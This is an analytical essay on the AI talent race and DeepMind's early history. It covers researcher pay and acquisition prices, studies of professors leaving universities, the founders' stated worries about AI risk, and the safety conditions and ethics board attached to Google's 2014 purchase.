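Google paid $44 million for Hinton's three-person company, or about $14.7 million per person. Sources disagree about both DeepMind's price and its number of staff. Reported prices in dollars run from $500 million to $650 million. Hassabis put the staff at around 100 at the time of the sale, while a job advert quoted by Business Insider implies 70 a few months later, in about the middle of 2014. These figures put DeepMind's price per person between $5 million ($500 million for 100 people) and about $9.3 million ($650 million for 70).

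These figures are based on purchase prices, so they don't measure pay. A company's price goes to its owners, who at DeepMind included outside investors such as Thiel and Musk, who did no research. Some of the 70 to 100 employees were not researchers either. In both deals, Google bought software or methods as well as people. The price also excludes the salaries Google went on to pay.

Still, the figure gives an idea of scale. Sutskever was one of the three people in Toronto, and an equal share of the sale would have been nearly eight times what OpenAI paid him in 2016, his best-paid year there. But an average can't show how much Google would have paid for him without Hinton. It also isn't a market rate for deep learning researchers, because it comes from a single sale of one exceptional group to a buyer with a determined rival.

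### How Facebook and Baidu recruited

Facebook had missed the auction and was competing with companies that already had deep learning groups. Zuckerberg recruited researchers himself. He phoned one he wanted to hire and introduced himself with "Hello, this is Mark, from Facebook", which Metz used as the subtitle of his chapter on the rivalry. In December 2013 Zuckerberg went to the field's annual conference at Lake Tahoe, the site of the auction a year earlier, and Facebook announced its new laboratory there.

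Facebook seems to have recruited LeCun, who did not want to leave New York University, by letting him stay there part-time and putting one of the laboratory's offices a block from the campus. Because he only partly left academia, the researchers behind the studies below had to decide whether to count someone like him.

Baidu, which had lost Hinton to Google, hired Ng in May 2014 and announced that it would spend $300 million over five years on a Silicon Valley research centre with a planned staff of about 200. That is $60 million a year, or $300,000 per planned employee, and it had to cover buildings and computers as well as pay. DeepMind's 2016 costs were about $390,000 per employee at Quartz's exchange rate, so Baidu's plan was ambitious but not extravagant.

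The $300 million was the figure Baidu announced, and companies trying to attract staff have good reason to announce large numbers. Ng left in 2017, before the five years were up. The $12 million Baidu offered Hinton and his students in 2012, before anyone was bidding against it, may be a better sign of how seriously it took the race.

Chief executives do not usually telephone individual researchers. That they did so here makes more sense in light of how few people were moving.

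### The move out of universities

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, which the Journal of Finance later published, Gofman and Jin (2022) counted the AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. They found 211 full or partial departures: 149 professors took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups. They call this an unprecedented brain drain. That may well be true for the departments concerned, but the departures averaged only about 14 a year across the continent, as many people as a mid-sized company can hire in a month.

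Students moved to industry in far larger numbers than professors. In a 2023 article in Science, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that roughly 70% of people with a new PhD in AI went into industry, compared with about 20% two decades earlier, according to MIT Sloan. The number of AI professors whom companies hired away each year rose eightfold from 2006, though Gofman and Jin's count suggests that it started from very few.

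The same article measured who produced the leading research. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Counting joint work with universities, companies already had the best result on standard tests 62% of the time before 2017, and 91% of the time from 2020 on. Model size exaggerates the change because it mostly reflects who can afford the computers.

The most detailed evidence on pay comes from economists who matched researchers' publications to US Census Bureau records of their jobs and earnings. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises their findings on 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. By 2019, 68% worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. Earnings at the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, in 2015 dollars, while those at the top of academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The best-paid people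 in industry went from earning about twice as much as the best-paid academics to earning five times as much.

The rise at the top coincided with AlexNet, as the books would suggest. But moves from universities to industry accelerated only around 2017, when Google researchers published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the network design that ChatGPT later used. By then Hinton had been at Google for four years. The larger migration came after the famous hires and most of the events in the books' central chapters.

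The Institute's summary opens with Hinton's move to Google, which it describes as "marking the beginning of a broader reorganization of AI research". Its own figures make that doubtful, because nearly half of the researchers already worked in industry in 2001. Economists can pick up such stories from books and newspapers. Gofman and Jin thank Metz in their acknowledgments and cite his article for Sutskever's pay. Relying on the article does no harm there, because anyone can check the figure in a tax return.

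The Census data also show that the researchers who drove the increase were young and went to "incumbent" firms, which the economists define as at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Facebook was founded in 2004 and OpenAI in 2015, so on a plain reading of the definition neither qualified by 2019, and Google would have qualified only at the end of the period. Much of the movement must have been to older companies that the books mention less, or not at all.

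### Cause and correlation

The effects of the departures are harder to establish. Gofman and Jin studied 504 people who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI start-ups. For each university, they compared the number of founders, and the money those founders raised, with the number of AI professors who had left earlier. Where the loss of tenured professors was one standard deviation higher (a fairly typical difference between universities), nearly 5% fewer students became founders four to six years later, and those who did raised about 20% less early funding.

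Gofman and Jin argue that the departures caused the decline because students learned less. Professors do not leave at random, so they checked several other explanations:

- A slump in the local economy might have hurt everyone. But 87% of the founders started their companies in a different city from their university, and they were affected more than those who stayed.
- The whole university might have been in decline. But graduates who founded other kinds of information technology start-ups showed no similar effect.
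- The best students might have gone elsewhere once the professors left. But the universities kept attracting winners of prestigious PhD fellowships in AI.

These checks make a causal effect more likely but don't prove it. A decline limited to a university's AI group could cause the university to lose both professors and future founders without affecting its other start-ups. The fellowship result is evidence against this explanation, but only for PhD students.

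The timing is also a little hard to explain. Departures one to three years before a student graduated had no measurable effect, which the paper attributes to those students having already had some teaching from the professors who left. That explanation works for a PhD or a four-year degree. But most master's courses last one or two years, so many master's students who graduated three years after a departure would have arrived after it, and the effect should have shown up for them.

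The effect was stronger for professors of deep learning, which fits the idea that they were scarce. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) used survival analysis, which estimates how long people stay in one situation before moving to another, and similarly found that deep learning researchers were much more likely to leave for industry. Companies also tended to recruit people whose work was already influential.

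That selection makes it hard to judge how industry affects researchers. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a paper due out in 2025, used a large database of publications and found that researchers' work became less novel and influential after they moved to companies. Some of that decline would probably have happened anyway. If companies hire people just after their most successful papers, their next papers will usually be less successful wherever they work.

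The Census study gives a better estimate of the earnings difference because it compares people who moved to industry with similar people who changed jobs within academia. Those who went to industry earned 63% more, published 65% fewer papers a year, and applied for or received far more patents. Their apparent loss of influence may therefore partly reflect a change in what they produce, since a company can use a discovery without publishing it.

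### The hiring contest of 2025 and 2026

The sums quoted for the recent contest are much larger, but the evidence for them is weaker. In June 2025 Altman said on a podcast that Meta (formerly Facebook) had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. As a rival, he had an interest in making Meta look desperate and his own staff look loyal. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, responded that only a few senior people had received offers around that size and that these were not simple signing bonuses. Bosworth had an interest too, but both men said that Meta had made some very large offers.

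The New York Times reported in the summer of 2025 that Meta had offered one young researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. That would be more than $60 million a year, over thirty times what OpenAI paid Sutskever in 2016 and more than Google paid for Hinton's company. The figure is less certain than Sutskever's pay, which comes from a tax return, because it is a press report of an offer that probably depended heavily on shares, whose eventual value nobody knew at the time.

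Acqui-hires have become larger too. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. A price per researcher would be meaningless for this deal because Scale AI had customers and substantial revenue, and most of its staff stayed at the company. Dividing DNNresearch's price by its three researchers has some meaning because that company had neither customers nor revenue.

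Zuckerberg has again been recruiting researchers himself, and companies are again competing for a small group of them. The biggest change is that many now already work for a competitor, whereas the most prominent ones between 2013 and 2016 came from universities. FutureSearch describes Anthropic and OpenAI expanding in London and recruiting from DeepMind. It also cites Reuters as reporting that four well-known Google researchers left in August 2026 to found a company called Discovery Loop. One of them was Jeff Dean, who had taken Hinton and his students to dinner at Lake Tahoe in 2012.

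Confirmed individual pay is harder to find now than it was for 2016. OpenAI's tax returns no longer list its researchers, and DeepMind's accounts give one total with no headcount. DeepMind's audited total for 2024 was £1.01 billion, nearly ten times the 2016 figure, but that is not enough to establish whether anyone there earned $100 million.

### Turning points and motives

The data support the books' claims that pay at the top rose enormously, that a few researchers received much of it, and that people left universities for companies. The books are less reliable on timing. AlexNet won its contest in the autumn of 2012 and the auction took place that December, so yearly earnings data cannot separate their effects, and top pay might have risen just as much without the auction.

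Pay records also can't show why anyone took a job. Sutskever's 2016 salary of $1.9 million is consistent with idealism, ambition or both. It was close to what the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned by the end of the Census study, so working for a nonprofit did not mean living modestly. But several companies wanted him, and he may have turned down a good deal more money.

The accounts contain even less evidence of safety worries. OpenAI's 2016 return, as Siviq reproduces it, lists "building a safety team" among the year's accomplishments but doesn't include the team's size, cost or members' names.

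## Safety worries in the founding of DeepMind

Legg and Hassabis were both researchers at University College London when they met in 2009, Legg in the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. They founded DeepMind the following year with Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis's, according to TIME's 2023 profile of Legg.

In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis and Legg bonded at a 2009 lecture in which Legg warned that superintelligent machines might subjugate or destroy humans. If that is right, the danger of AI was part of their friendship before they had a company or funding.

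Writings from the time show that Legg gave such lectures, but not which one Hassabis heard. Wood (2009), in *Machine super intelligence*, announced a free two-hour talk by Legg at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October. The last item in Legg's outline was whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a late-December blog post, mentions another recent talk at the Gatsby Unit on "the singularity", a futurists' term for the moment when machines overtake people and change becomes unpredictable. The Gatsby talk seems the likelier one, since Hassabis worked at the university that housed the unit, but neither source mentions him attending.

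### Money from Thiel and Musk

Few people in 2010 wanted to pay for work on AGI, but the founders found a willing funder in Thiel, according to Millicosm's review of Mallaby's book. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, an American conference for people who expected superhuman AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

Metz and colleagues, telling Hassabis's side, write that he walked into a cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco town house and saw a chessboard in the living room. Hassabis had once been the second-best player in the world under 14, and he knew that Thiel loved chess. He told them that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting and meant chess to be his "unique hook". Thiel and his venture capital firm agreed to invest £1.4 million, about $2.25 million at the time.

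If Hassabis prepared for a year, he started around mid-2009, before Legg's Birkbeck lecture. He may therefore already have been planning a company when he heard Legg speak, but this is weak evidence because people round such figures.

The founders reached Thiel through people who worried about AI, but he may have had other reasons for investing. According to a review of Mallaby's book posted on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would have backed it. By late 2012 he thought it had become too expensive and too mainstream, and he declined to invest more.

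Fear played a clearer part in Musk's investment. About two years after the party, Hassabis met Musk at a conference organised by Thiel's fund and arranged a tour of SpaceX. Over lunch there, Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them. Musk had not thought of that, and Metz and colleagues write that he was speechless. He soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology, breaking his informal rule against investing in companies he did not run.

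This is good evidence that Hassabis knew the argument about dangerous AI and could put it well. It is weaker evidence of how much the danger worried him, because he had gone to some trouble to meet a rich man, and the warning, even if sincere, was also the remark most likely to interest him.

The Times article also makes the stronger claim that the founders "wholeheartedly believed" that understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. The reporters give no source for this, and the quotation from Suleyman that follows is much more modest. He says only that the technology will bring huge benefits and that the goal is to reduce the downsides, which many people who make medicines or aircraft could say of their work.

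Metz had told much of this story before, in *Genius Makers*. The book covers the founding in one chapter, "Ambition", along with DeepMind's early research and its sale. Five chapters on neural networks come first, so DeepMind looks like a late arrival. The 2023 article instead begins the story with the DeepMind founders' search for money, before Hinton's auction.

### What Legg wrote, 2008 to 2011

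Legg wrote about the danger of AI before, during and after the founding, so readers don't have to rely on anyone's memory of his views. The earliest substantial text is his doctoral thesis, which he finished in 2008 under Marcus Hutter, the theorist who had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent machine. No computer could run AIXI in full, but Legg used it to define intelligence and study its limits. In the last chapter, he considered whether people could and should build such a machine.

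David Wood, who chaired the Birkbeck lecture, published an account of it two days later. Legg published his blog post at the end of the year, and in 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, he answered written questions about AI risk for LessWrong.

| | Danger | Probability of disaster | When human-level AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis, 2008 | Unprecedented wealth if people use it safely, or "some kind of a nightmare scenario" | None given | No date, but possibly in the foreseeable future |
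| Lecture, October 2009 | Powerful AI arrives before anyone has a practical theory of how to make it safe | None given | Early 2020s |
| Blog post, December 2009 | Not discussed | None given | Most likely 2025, on average 2028, with a 90% chance of 2018 to 2036 |
| Written answers, 2011 | Human extinction, with AI as his "number 1 risk for this century" | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |

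In his thesis, Legg argued only that nobody could rule out superintelligent machines, not that they were coming. He pointed out that brains are small and slow by engineering standards. The wires on a microchip of the time were about 20 times thinner than a nerve fibre and carried signals about 4 million times faster. He was sure that if a machine reached human intelligence, someone would soon build a larger one. That machine might then design still better ones, a process the mathematician I. J. Good had called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Legg thought even a small chance of such enormous effects was reason to prepare early, because waiting until the machines looked imminent would leave too little time to think.

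Only about two of the thesis's 148 main pages discuss whether building such machines is a good idea, but they give the danger more than a passing mention. Legg praised the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, and listed Thiel among the speakers at its 2007 conference. Two years before DeepMind was founded, he already knew which people took the subject seriously and which of them were wealthy.

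The lecture was more alarming. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes the last of Legg's 43 slides. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s ordinary desktop computers would do a thousand trillion calculations a second, researchers would have powerful learning algorithms, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on AGI modelled on the brain. Some would get promising results and be allowed to use supercomputers a thousand times faster. Wood writes that superintelligence might then suddenly appear, with unpredictable results.

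But Legg did not expect a practical theory of "Friendly AI" by then. Yudkowsky used this term for AI that would remain safe for humanity however intelligent it became. Wood considered two responses. Researchers could move from AGI to safety, which he thought would be very hard to arrange because they worked independently in many countries, or everyone could hope that AGI would take longer, which he called reckless. He did not include founding a company to build AGI first.

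The blog post is almost entirely about forecasting, but Legg showed some worry in the comments. When a reader objected that Josh Tenenbaum, an expert on both AI and the mind, strongly disagreed with Legg's dates, Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right."

When asked in 2011 how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he gave a range of 5% to 50%, but added that nobody had a good estimate. He took the question to mean extinction within about a year of human-level AI. He also didn't know how fast a human-level machine could improve itself. He thought its human builders would probably scale it up first, and that its own improvements after that might be very fast or impossible.

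His predicted dates for human-level AI were steadier, but his memory of them changed a little. In 2023 he told TIME that more than two decades earlier, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, he had estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and that he had never changed his mind. The 2009 post confirms that he had held a similar view for ten years, but in it he gives 2025 as his original prediction and 2028 as the average of a more careful estimate he had just made. The difference is trivial as a forecast, but it shows how easily someone can misremember a later estimate as their first.

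Hassabis left much less writing about risk from these years. At the 2010 Singularity Summit he spoke about using neuroscience as a guide to building AGI, and Legg spoke about measuring machine intelligence. Both chose subjects that would help someone build AGI, though many in the audience would have welcomed a talk on safety. A business plan from 2010 would be better evidence of what the founders promised investors, but none seems to be public.

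### One careful group

In passages quoted in the LessWrong review, Mallaby attributes a more specific plan to Hassabis. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd but agreed with them that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used that word for a world with a single decision-making body at the top, but here it means that one group builds AGI before anyone else. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to work only on safe superintelligence. His models were the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in secret, and the hidden space station in *Ender's Game*, a novel about a child prodigy who saves humanity.

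The argument for such a group depends on several premises:

1. AGI is possible fairly soon, so someone will build it whether or not the careful people do.
2. The first group to build it will gain a lead that others cannot easily close.
3. Making AGI safe takes time, and close competitors would not allow that time.
4. One group can get ahead and stay there, because few people have the skills and secrecy keeps others from copying the work.
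5. That group will remain careful when it is ahead, and whoever pays for it will allow this.

Legg's writings support the first three, with some doubt about the second. He was unsure how fast machines could improve themselves, and if improvement is slow, a second group could catch up and being first would matter much less. On the third, he warned in 2011 that greater awareness of the danger could lead large companies or governments to "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

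The fourth premise looks weakest. In his Halloween scenario, Legg himself had expected many groups to be working on AGI by the early 2020s. The key ideas in deep learning came from universities and appeared in open papers. Once the talent race began, a London start-up had little chance of employing everyone with the right skills. Secrecy might have slowed DeepMind's rivals for a while, but it could also have caused the panic Legg feared if they found out what the company was doing. It would also have left outsiders with no way to check that the group was being careful.

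The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for the fifth premise. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby points out that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientists, could not control how the bomb was used. The government paid for the secluded laboratory that made the scientists' work possible, and it decided what to do with the result.

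In another blog post in 2009, Legg criticised the Singularity Institute for apparently wanting one centrally coordinated effort to build a provably safe system. He thought betting on a single, tightly constrained design would almost certainly fail. He preferred a parent organisation that would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and bring in new ones. General work on safety would continue in the background until one team got close, and then everyone would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

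Legg's plan resembles Hassabis's in that its parent organisation would still be one body with the power to decide when to slow down. The plans differ on when the safety work should happen. Hassabis's secluded scientists would work on safe superintelligence from the start, while Legg would mostly wait until there was something to make safe. Legg gave his reason in 2011, when he was asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. He called it a chicken-and-egg problem, since nobody yet agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work.

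Both plans also conveniently make the safest course the most exciting one. Anyone who accepts the single-builder argument can work on AGI as fast as possible and regard the speed as a precaution. The argument may still be right, but a founder's belief in it is poor evidence for it.

The evidence that Hassabis held this view so early is also thinner than the evidence for Legg's views. Mallaby writes that the idea came up in conversation "periodically", which suggests he relied on people's memories. By the time he interviewed them, OpenAI and others had made a single careful group impossible, and people can remember a lost plan as clearer and nobler than it was.

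### What DeepMind did before 2014

Before 2014, DeepMind's best-known work was teaching neural networks to play Atari games. DeepMind used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards, in this case the score on the screen. The team managed some of the easier games by itself. To go further, it turned to David Silver, a reinforcement learning expert who had worked with Hassabis at his games company and left exhausted. In December 2013, DeepMind showed its program playing Breakout to researchers at the field's main conference and released a paper covering seven games.

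Legg's 2011 answers suggest one reason DeepMind chose games. Asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was no more than about five years away, he said it would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw sights and sounds and carry what it learned from one game to another. The Atari program learned from the pixels on the screen but had to start again for each game, so it met only part of his test. Still, the company's main project was an attempt to produce the kind of result that Legg had named as a sign that AGI was near, and in the same interview he had called AI the century's greatest risk.

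DeepMind produced no well-known safety papers in its first three years, although one could reasonably expect a company founded for safety to begin with safety research. This is weak evidence about whether its founders were sincere. Legg's chicken-and-egg problem gave him a consistent reason for not starting there, and in 2010 DeepMind had no system that anyone needed to make safe. Very few people anywhere were publishing technical work on the subject. The lack of papers does show, however, that safety research was not the company's main activity.

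Hiring is a better test, because a start-up with little money has to choose the people it needs most. A company interested only in building AGI would also have wanted Silver, an expert in making programs learn. Legg told TIME that he often raised AGI and its risks with job applicants, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers" and he wanted to know whether applicants were comfortable thinking far beyond the technology of the day. This tested whether they took AGI seriously, but it could not have shown whether they knew how to make it safe.

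It is also unclear when Legg began these conversations. Lila Ibrahim, the colleague TIME quotes about them, joined DeepMind in 2018. She said that talking to Legg had made her worry about her children's future. TIME reports that Legg went on to lead DeepMind's technical safety team for AGI but does not give the team's start date.

DeepMind's quietness in its early years fits the plan for a secret, careful group, but it can also be explained more simply by a concern for reputation. In the comments on his 2009 post, Legg wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no presence on the internet and left AGI out of their papers for fear of looking like cranks. A new company hoping to recruit respected scientists had the same reason to be discreet. When LessWrong published his answers in 2011, it introduced him as a researcher on theoretical models of intelligent machines and did not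 mention DeepMind.

Hassabis's promise to stay independent is slightly better evidence of concern. Metz and colleagues write that he believed independence was the best way to stop the technology from becoming dangerous. But most founders want to keep control of their companies, and this account of his reasons dates from a decade later.

The three founders also seem to have wanted different things. Hassabis told Mallaby that the true reason to build AI was "to draw closer to what might be called God", by which he meant whatever intelligence might have designed the universe. That scientific ambition would have been enough to start an AI company even if he had never heard of Yudkowsky. Millicosm's reviewer writes that Suleyman never believed superintelligence was coming and was more interested in practical matters such as better pagers for nurses. The LessWrong reviewer of the same book credits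 Suleyman with a consistent interest in AI's risks and says he was the DeepMind leader who most wanted outside oversight. Both reviewers can be right, since Suleyman could worry about what a powerful company would do with AI without expecting machines to take over.

The evidence of sincere concern about safety is strongest for Legg. He wrote about the danger before he had a company to promote, when doing so could only harm his reputation, and he kept writing about it afterwards. But even he does not describe DeepMind as a safety project in these early writings. Most likely, the founders set out to build AGI, Legg took the risk of disaster seriously, and all three expected to deal with safety as the technology advanced.

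Before 2014, the founders could discuss extinction with investors, ask job candidates about it or write about it online without giving up money or control. That changed when large companies offered to buy DeepMind and the founders had to decide what to demand in return.

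## DeepMind's sale to Google and its safety conditions

When Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014, they gave up the independence that Hassabis had regarded as a safeguard. In its place, they asked for two conditions: a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology and an independent board to oversee any AGI that DeepMind built.

### Why DeepMind sold

Metz and colleagues explain the sale by the talent race, in which DeepMind had to compete with Google and Facebook for researchers.

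Mallaby puts more weight on investors. Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012, and the LessWrong reviewer of Mallaby's book writes that Hassabis disliked the time and effort that fundraising took. Hassabis was not keen on joining Google either, but a rich owner would let him get on with research. The reviewer thinks he chose being a scientist over deciding what happens to AGI.

Olson stresses computing power. According to *Supremacy by Parmy Olson* (2025), a reader's summary of her book, Hassabis had enough money to attract good scientists but lacked Google's supercomputers and cloud systems. Mallaby's account supports this. The LessWrong reviewer says Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. The need for computing power better explains why he preferred Google to other buyers than why he sold at all.

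Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, that Hassabis did not need to sell. DeepMind had plenty of cash, and he had sketched a plan to pay for research by making games. There was some reason to doubt this plan, since his earlier games studio, Elixir, had released several disappointing games before he closed it in 2005.

Hodson and Metz can both be right, because DeepMind had enough cash to stay small but far too little to compete with Google for researchers. According to *Google buys artificial intelligence startup DeepMind for $500 million*, a January 2014 news report, DeepMind had raised more than $50 million and had about 50 employees. At $300,000 a year per employee, the figure implied by Baidu's plan for its Silicon Valley centre, 50 people would cost $15 million a year, so DeepMind could have survived for some time on what it had raised.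 But in 2015, under Google, its staff and related costs came to £44.2 million. At that rate, $50 million would have lasted about nine months.

The LessWrong reviewer points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent laboratory could raise enough money, though with difficulty. But they raised it after investors had seen much better evidence that AI could make money than existed in 2013, when Hassabis had to decide whether to sell and DeepMind's most impressive product was a program that played Atari games. Both laboratories also took billions from large technology companies.

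These reasons for selling have little to do with safety. If anything, the founders gave up some safety for money and computers, and hoped the conditions would limit the loss.

### The bids

Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind by the end of 2012, according to three people who spoke to Metz and colleagues. Hodson writes that Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating. Both accounts can be true if the first approaches were informal, but the dates complicate the story that Page wanted the company after he saw its program play Atari games. DeepMind did not show the program publicly until December 2013, so either Page saw an early private version or Google was interested before he saw it. Mallaby suggests that Musk prompted Page's interest by bragging to him about his own investment in DeepMind, which would make Musk partly responsible for a sale he later tried to prevent.

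Google confirmed the purchase but not the price, and the first reports gave different figures. The technology news site Re/code reported $400 million, and its rival The Information reported more than $500 million. Silicon Republic's *Google acquires AI start-up DeepMind Technologies for US$500m* (2014) also used the higher figure, and cited Re/code as saying that Page had led the deal himself. Hodson gives $600 million, while Olson gives $650 million, as do Metz and colleagues.

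At the exchange rate of the time, $650 million was just under £400 million, so Re/code's source may have mistaken pounds for dollars, though this is only a guess. The estimates may also differ because the founders and early employees had to stay for several years to collect all their money, and a total that included only what Google paid at once would have been lower.

Facebook's offer matters more to the question of motive. Metz and colleagues write that Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout but would not agree to their conditions. The summary of Olson's book and the LessWrong review both say only that Facebook offered more money for the company. These accounts differ on who gave up money when DeepMind refused. Hodson reports that early investors earned a 5,000% return from the Google sale, which would have turned Thiel's £1.4 million into about £70 million. If Facebook bid more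 for the whole company, those investors also gave up money and had reason to object. The refusal is better evidence of the founders' sincerity if only their own share would have been larger, because they alone gave up money.

It is also not certain that DeepMind turned Facebook down. According to the January 2014 news report, the talks reached an advanced stage and fell through late in 2013, but the report does not identify who ended them. Zuckerberg may have ended them when he heard the conditions. The later accounts agree that DeepMind turned him down, but the reporters probably heard this from people on DeepMind's side.

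Mallaby gives a different reason for the refusal, unrelated to safety. After talking to Zuckerberg, Hassabis decided that Zuckerberg did not understand that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. An ambitious scientist might have turned down Facebook for that reason alone.

Musk made the third bid. Mallaby dates it to early 2014, only a few weeks before Google completed its purchase, and writes that Musk wanted to buy DeepMind "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity". Mallaby says little about why the founders rejected him. The LessWrong reviewer thinks Musk might have struggled to raise enough money without Thiel's support, and notes that sources conflict over whether Musk or Google promised DeepMind more autonomy. If Musk did, the founders chose better computers over more independence, which would weaken the argument that safety decided the sale.

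### What the founders asked for

News reports in January 2014 already listed the board as one of DeepMind's conditions, so the founders did not invent it afterwards to make the sale look better. Metz and colleagues describe it as a group of technologists and ethicists who would oversee DeepMind's AGI technology. According to some early reports, the military ban also covered intelligence work.

Nearly everything publicly known about the board's legal form comes from Hodson. A person familiar with the transaction told him that in the year before the sale the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior London barristers. By this account, the agreement gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, so Google could not take over the technology on its own. The source insisted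 that the agreement was much more than a gesture and gave DeepMind "solid legal backing".

Nobody has published the contract, so this account rests on one anonymous person's description of it. DeepMind would not answer Hodson's detailed questions about the contract. It told him that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days, which neither confirms nor denies that the agreement existed.

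Even if the description is accurate, the agreement had a serious weakness, because it covered AGI, which nobody had built, and Hodson does not explain who would decide when DeepMind had built it. Until then, Google could use DeepMind's other technology as it liked, except for military purposes. A buyer who thought AGI was decades away could accept the board while giving up almost nothing.

Enforcement was another problem. Google became DeepMind's only shareholder, and a company rarely sues its owner. Unless the contract gave enforcement rights to the board's members or some other outsider, DeepMind would have had to enforce it against Google, which also funded it.

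### One meeting at SpaceX

The board first met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Metz and colleagues base their account on interviews with three people familiar with the meeting. Page came with Schmidt and Google's other founder, Sergey Brin. Other attendees included Musk, Hoffman and Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival.

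The founders reported that they were pressing ahead and knew the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", in which he warned that AI could cause an explosion of disinformation and that people who lost their jobs to AI would blame Google. He argued that the company would need to share its wealth with them through a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

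Jobs and disinformation were not the safety worries the founders had described to investors. The founders had asked for a board to control AGI, but the only talk anyone has described in detail was mostly about unemployment. Reporters may have picked that talk for its title. Still, if the board members could not agree that job losses were a problem, they would have struggled to agree on when Google should hold back a valuable machine.

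Metz and colleagues write that the board never met again. Its membership probably explains much of this. Page, Brin and Schmidt controlled the company that the board was supposed to restrain. Musk and Hoffman helped fund OpenAI, which Musk and Altman announced four months later. The new lab ended any hope that one careful group would build AGI alone.

Hassabis was angry about this. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong review, Mallaby writes that Musk and Hoffman had accepted an invitation made in good faith, listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard "to double-cross him". This is Hassabis's side of the story. Musk already had his own reasons, including his quarrel with Page that summer, and he hardly needed a private meeting to learn that DeepMind wanted to build AGI, since Hassabis had announced it publicly in 2010.

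Google would have had to replace at least two board members once OpenAI was founded, because people who fund a competitor cannot be told a company's secret plans, but it could have found others. About two years after the sale, Hassabis told an interviewer that he expected to disclose the board's membership soon and was working on a similar outside board for several companies. The names were still secret when Hodson wrote his article in 2019.

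A source close to both companies told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on the Ethics Board. If that was the same body that met at SpaceX, it was never very independent, because at least six of the people at that meeting worked for Google or its subsidiary.

### Project Mario

The founders next asked for much more than an ethics board. From 2015 to 2019 they negotiated with Google over DeepMind's independence, under the code name Project Mario. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* gives the fullest account of the talks. The timing was promising because Google had announced, four days before the SpaceX meeting, that it would become one of several companies under a new parent, Alphabet, and it was easy to imagine DeepMind as another.

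Under the founders' plan, DeepMind would have a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent. Neither company could win a vote against the other without at least two of the independent members, so whoever chose them would have had the most influence over the result. Although others could outvote the founders, three seats would have increased their power, because they had already sold the company and had no votes to lose.

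Sundar Pichai, who became Google's chief executive in the reorganisation, objected. The LessWrong reviewer finds him a little short-sighted about AI in Mallaby's account of their dealings around 2017, and thinks Page and Brin understood AI better but were no longer active enough to compensate. Still, Pichai had ordinary business reasons to object. According to Hodson, DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million. A parent company that covers such large losses normally expects to keep control.

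The founders then looked for money elsewhere, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion. This is surprising if Hassabis still thought Hoffman had betrayed him about two years earlier. The pledge would not have covered DeepMind's losses for 2018 and 2019, which were $572 million and about $660 million. It also could not have forced a sale, because Google owned DeepMind's software. If the founders had left, they could have taken only what they knew and any colleagues who chose to follow them.

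Those colleagues gave the founders their strongest leverage with Google. Hodson writes that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and that Google would rather have them working for it through DeepMind than lose them to Facebook or Apple. Google seems to have recognized this in 2017 when, according to Metz and colleagues, the founders tried to break away. It gave them and their staff higher salaries and more shares, and they stayed.

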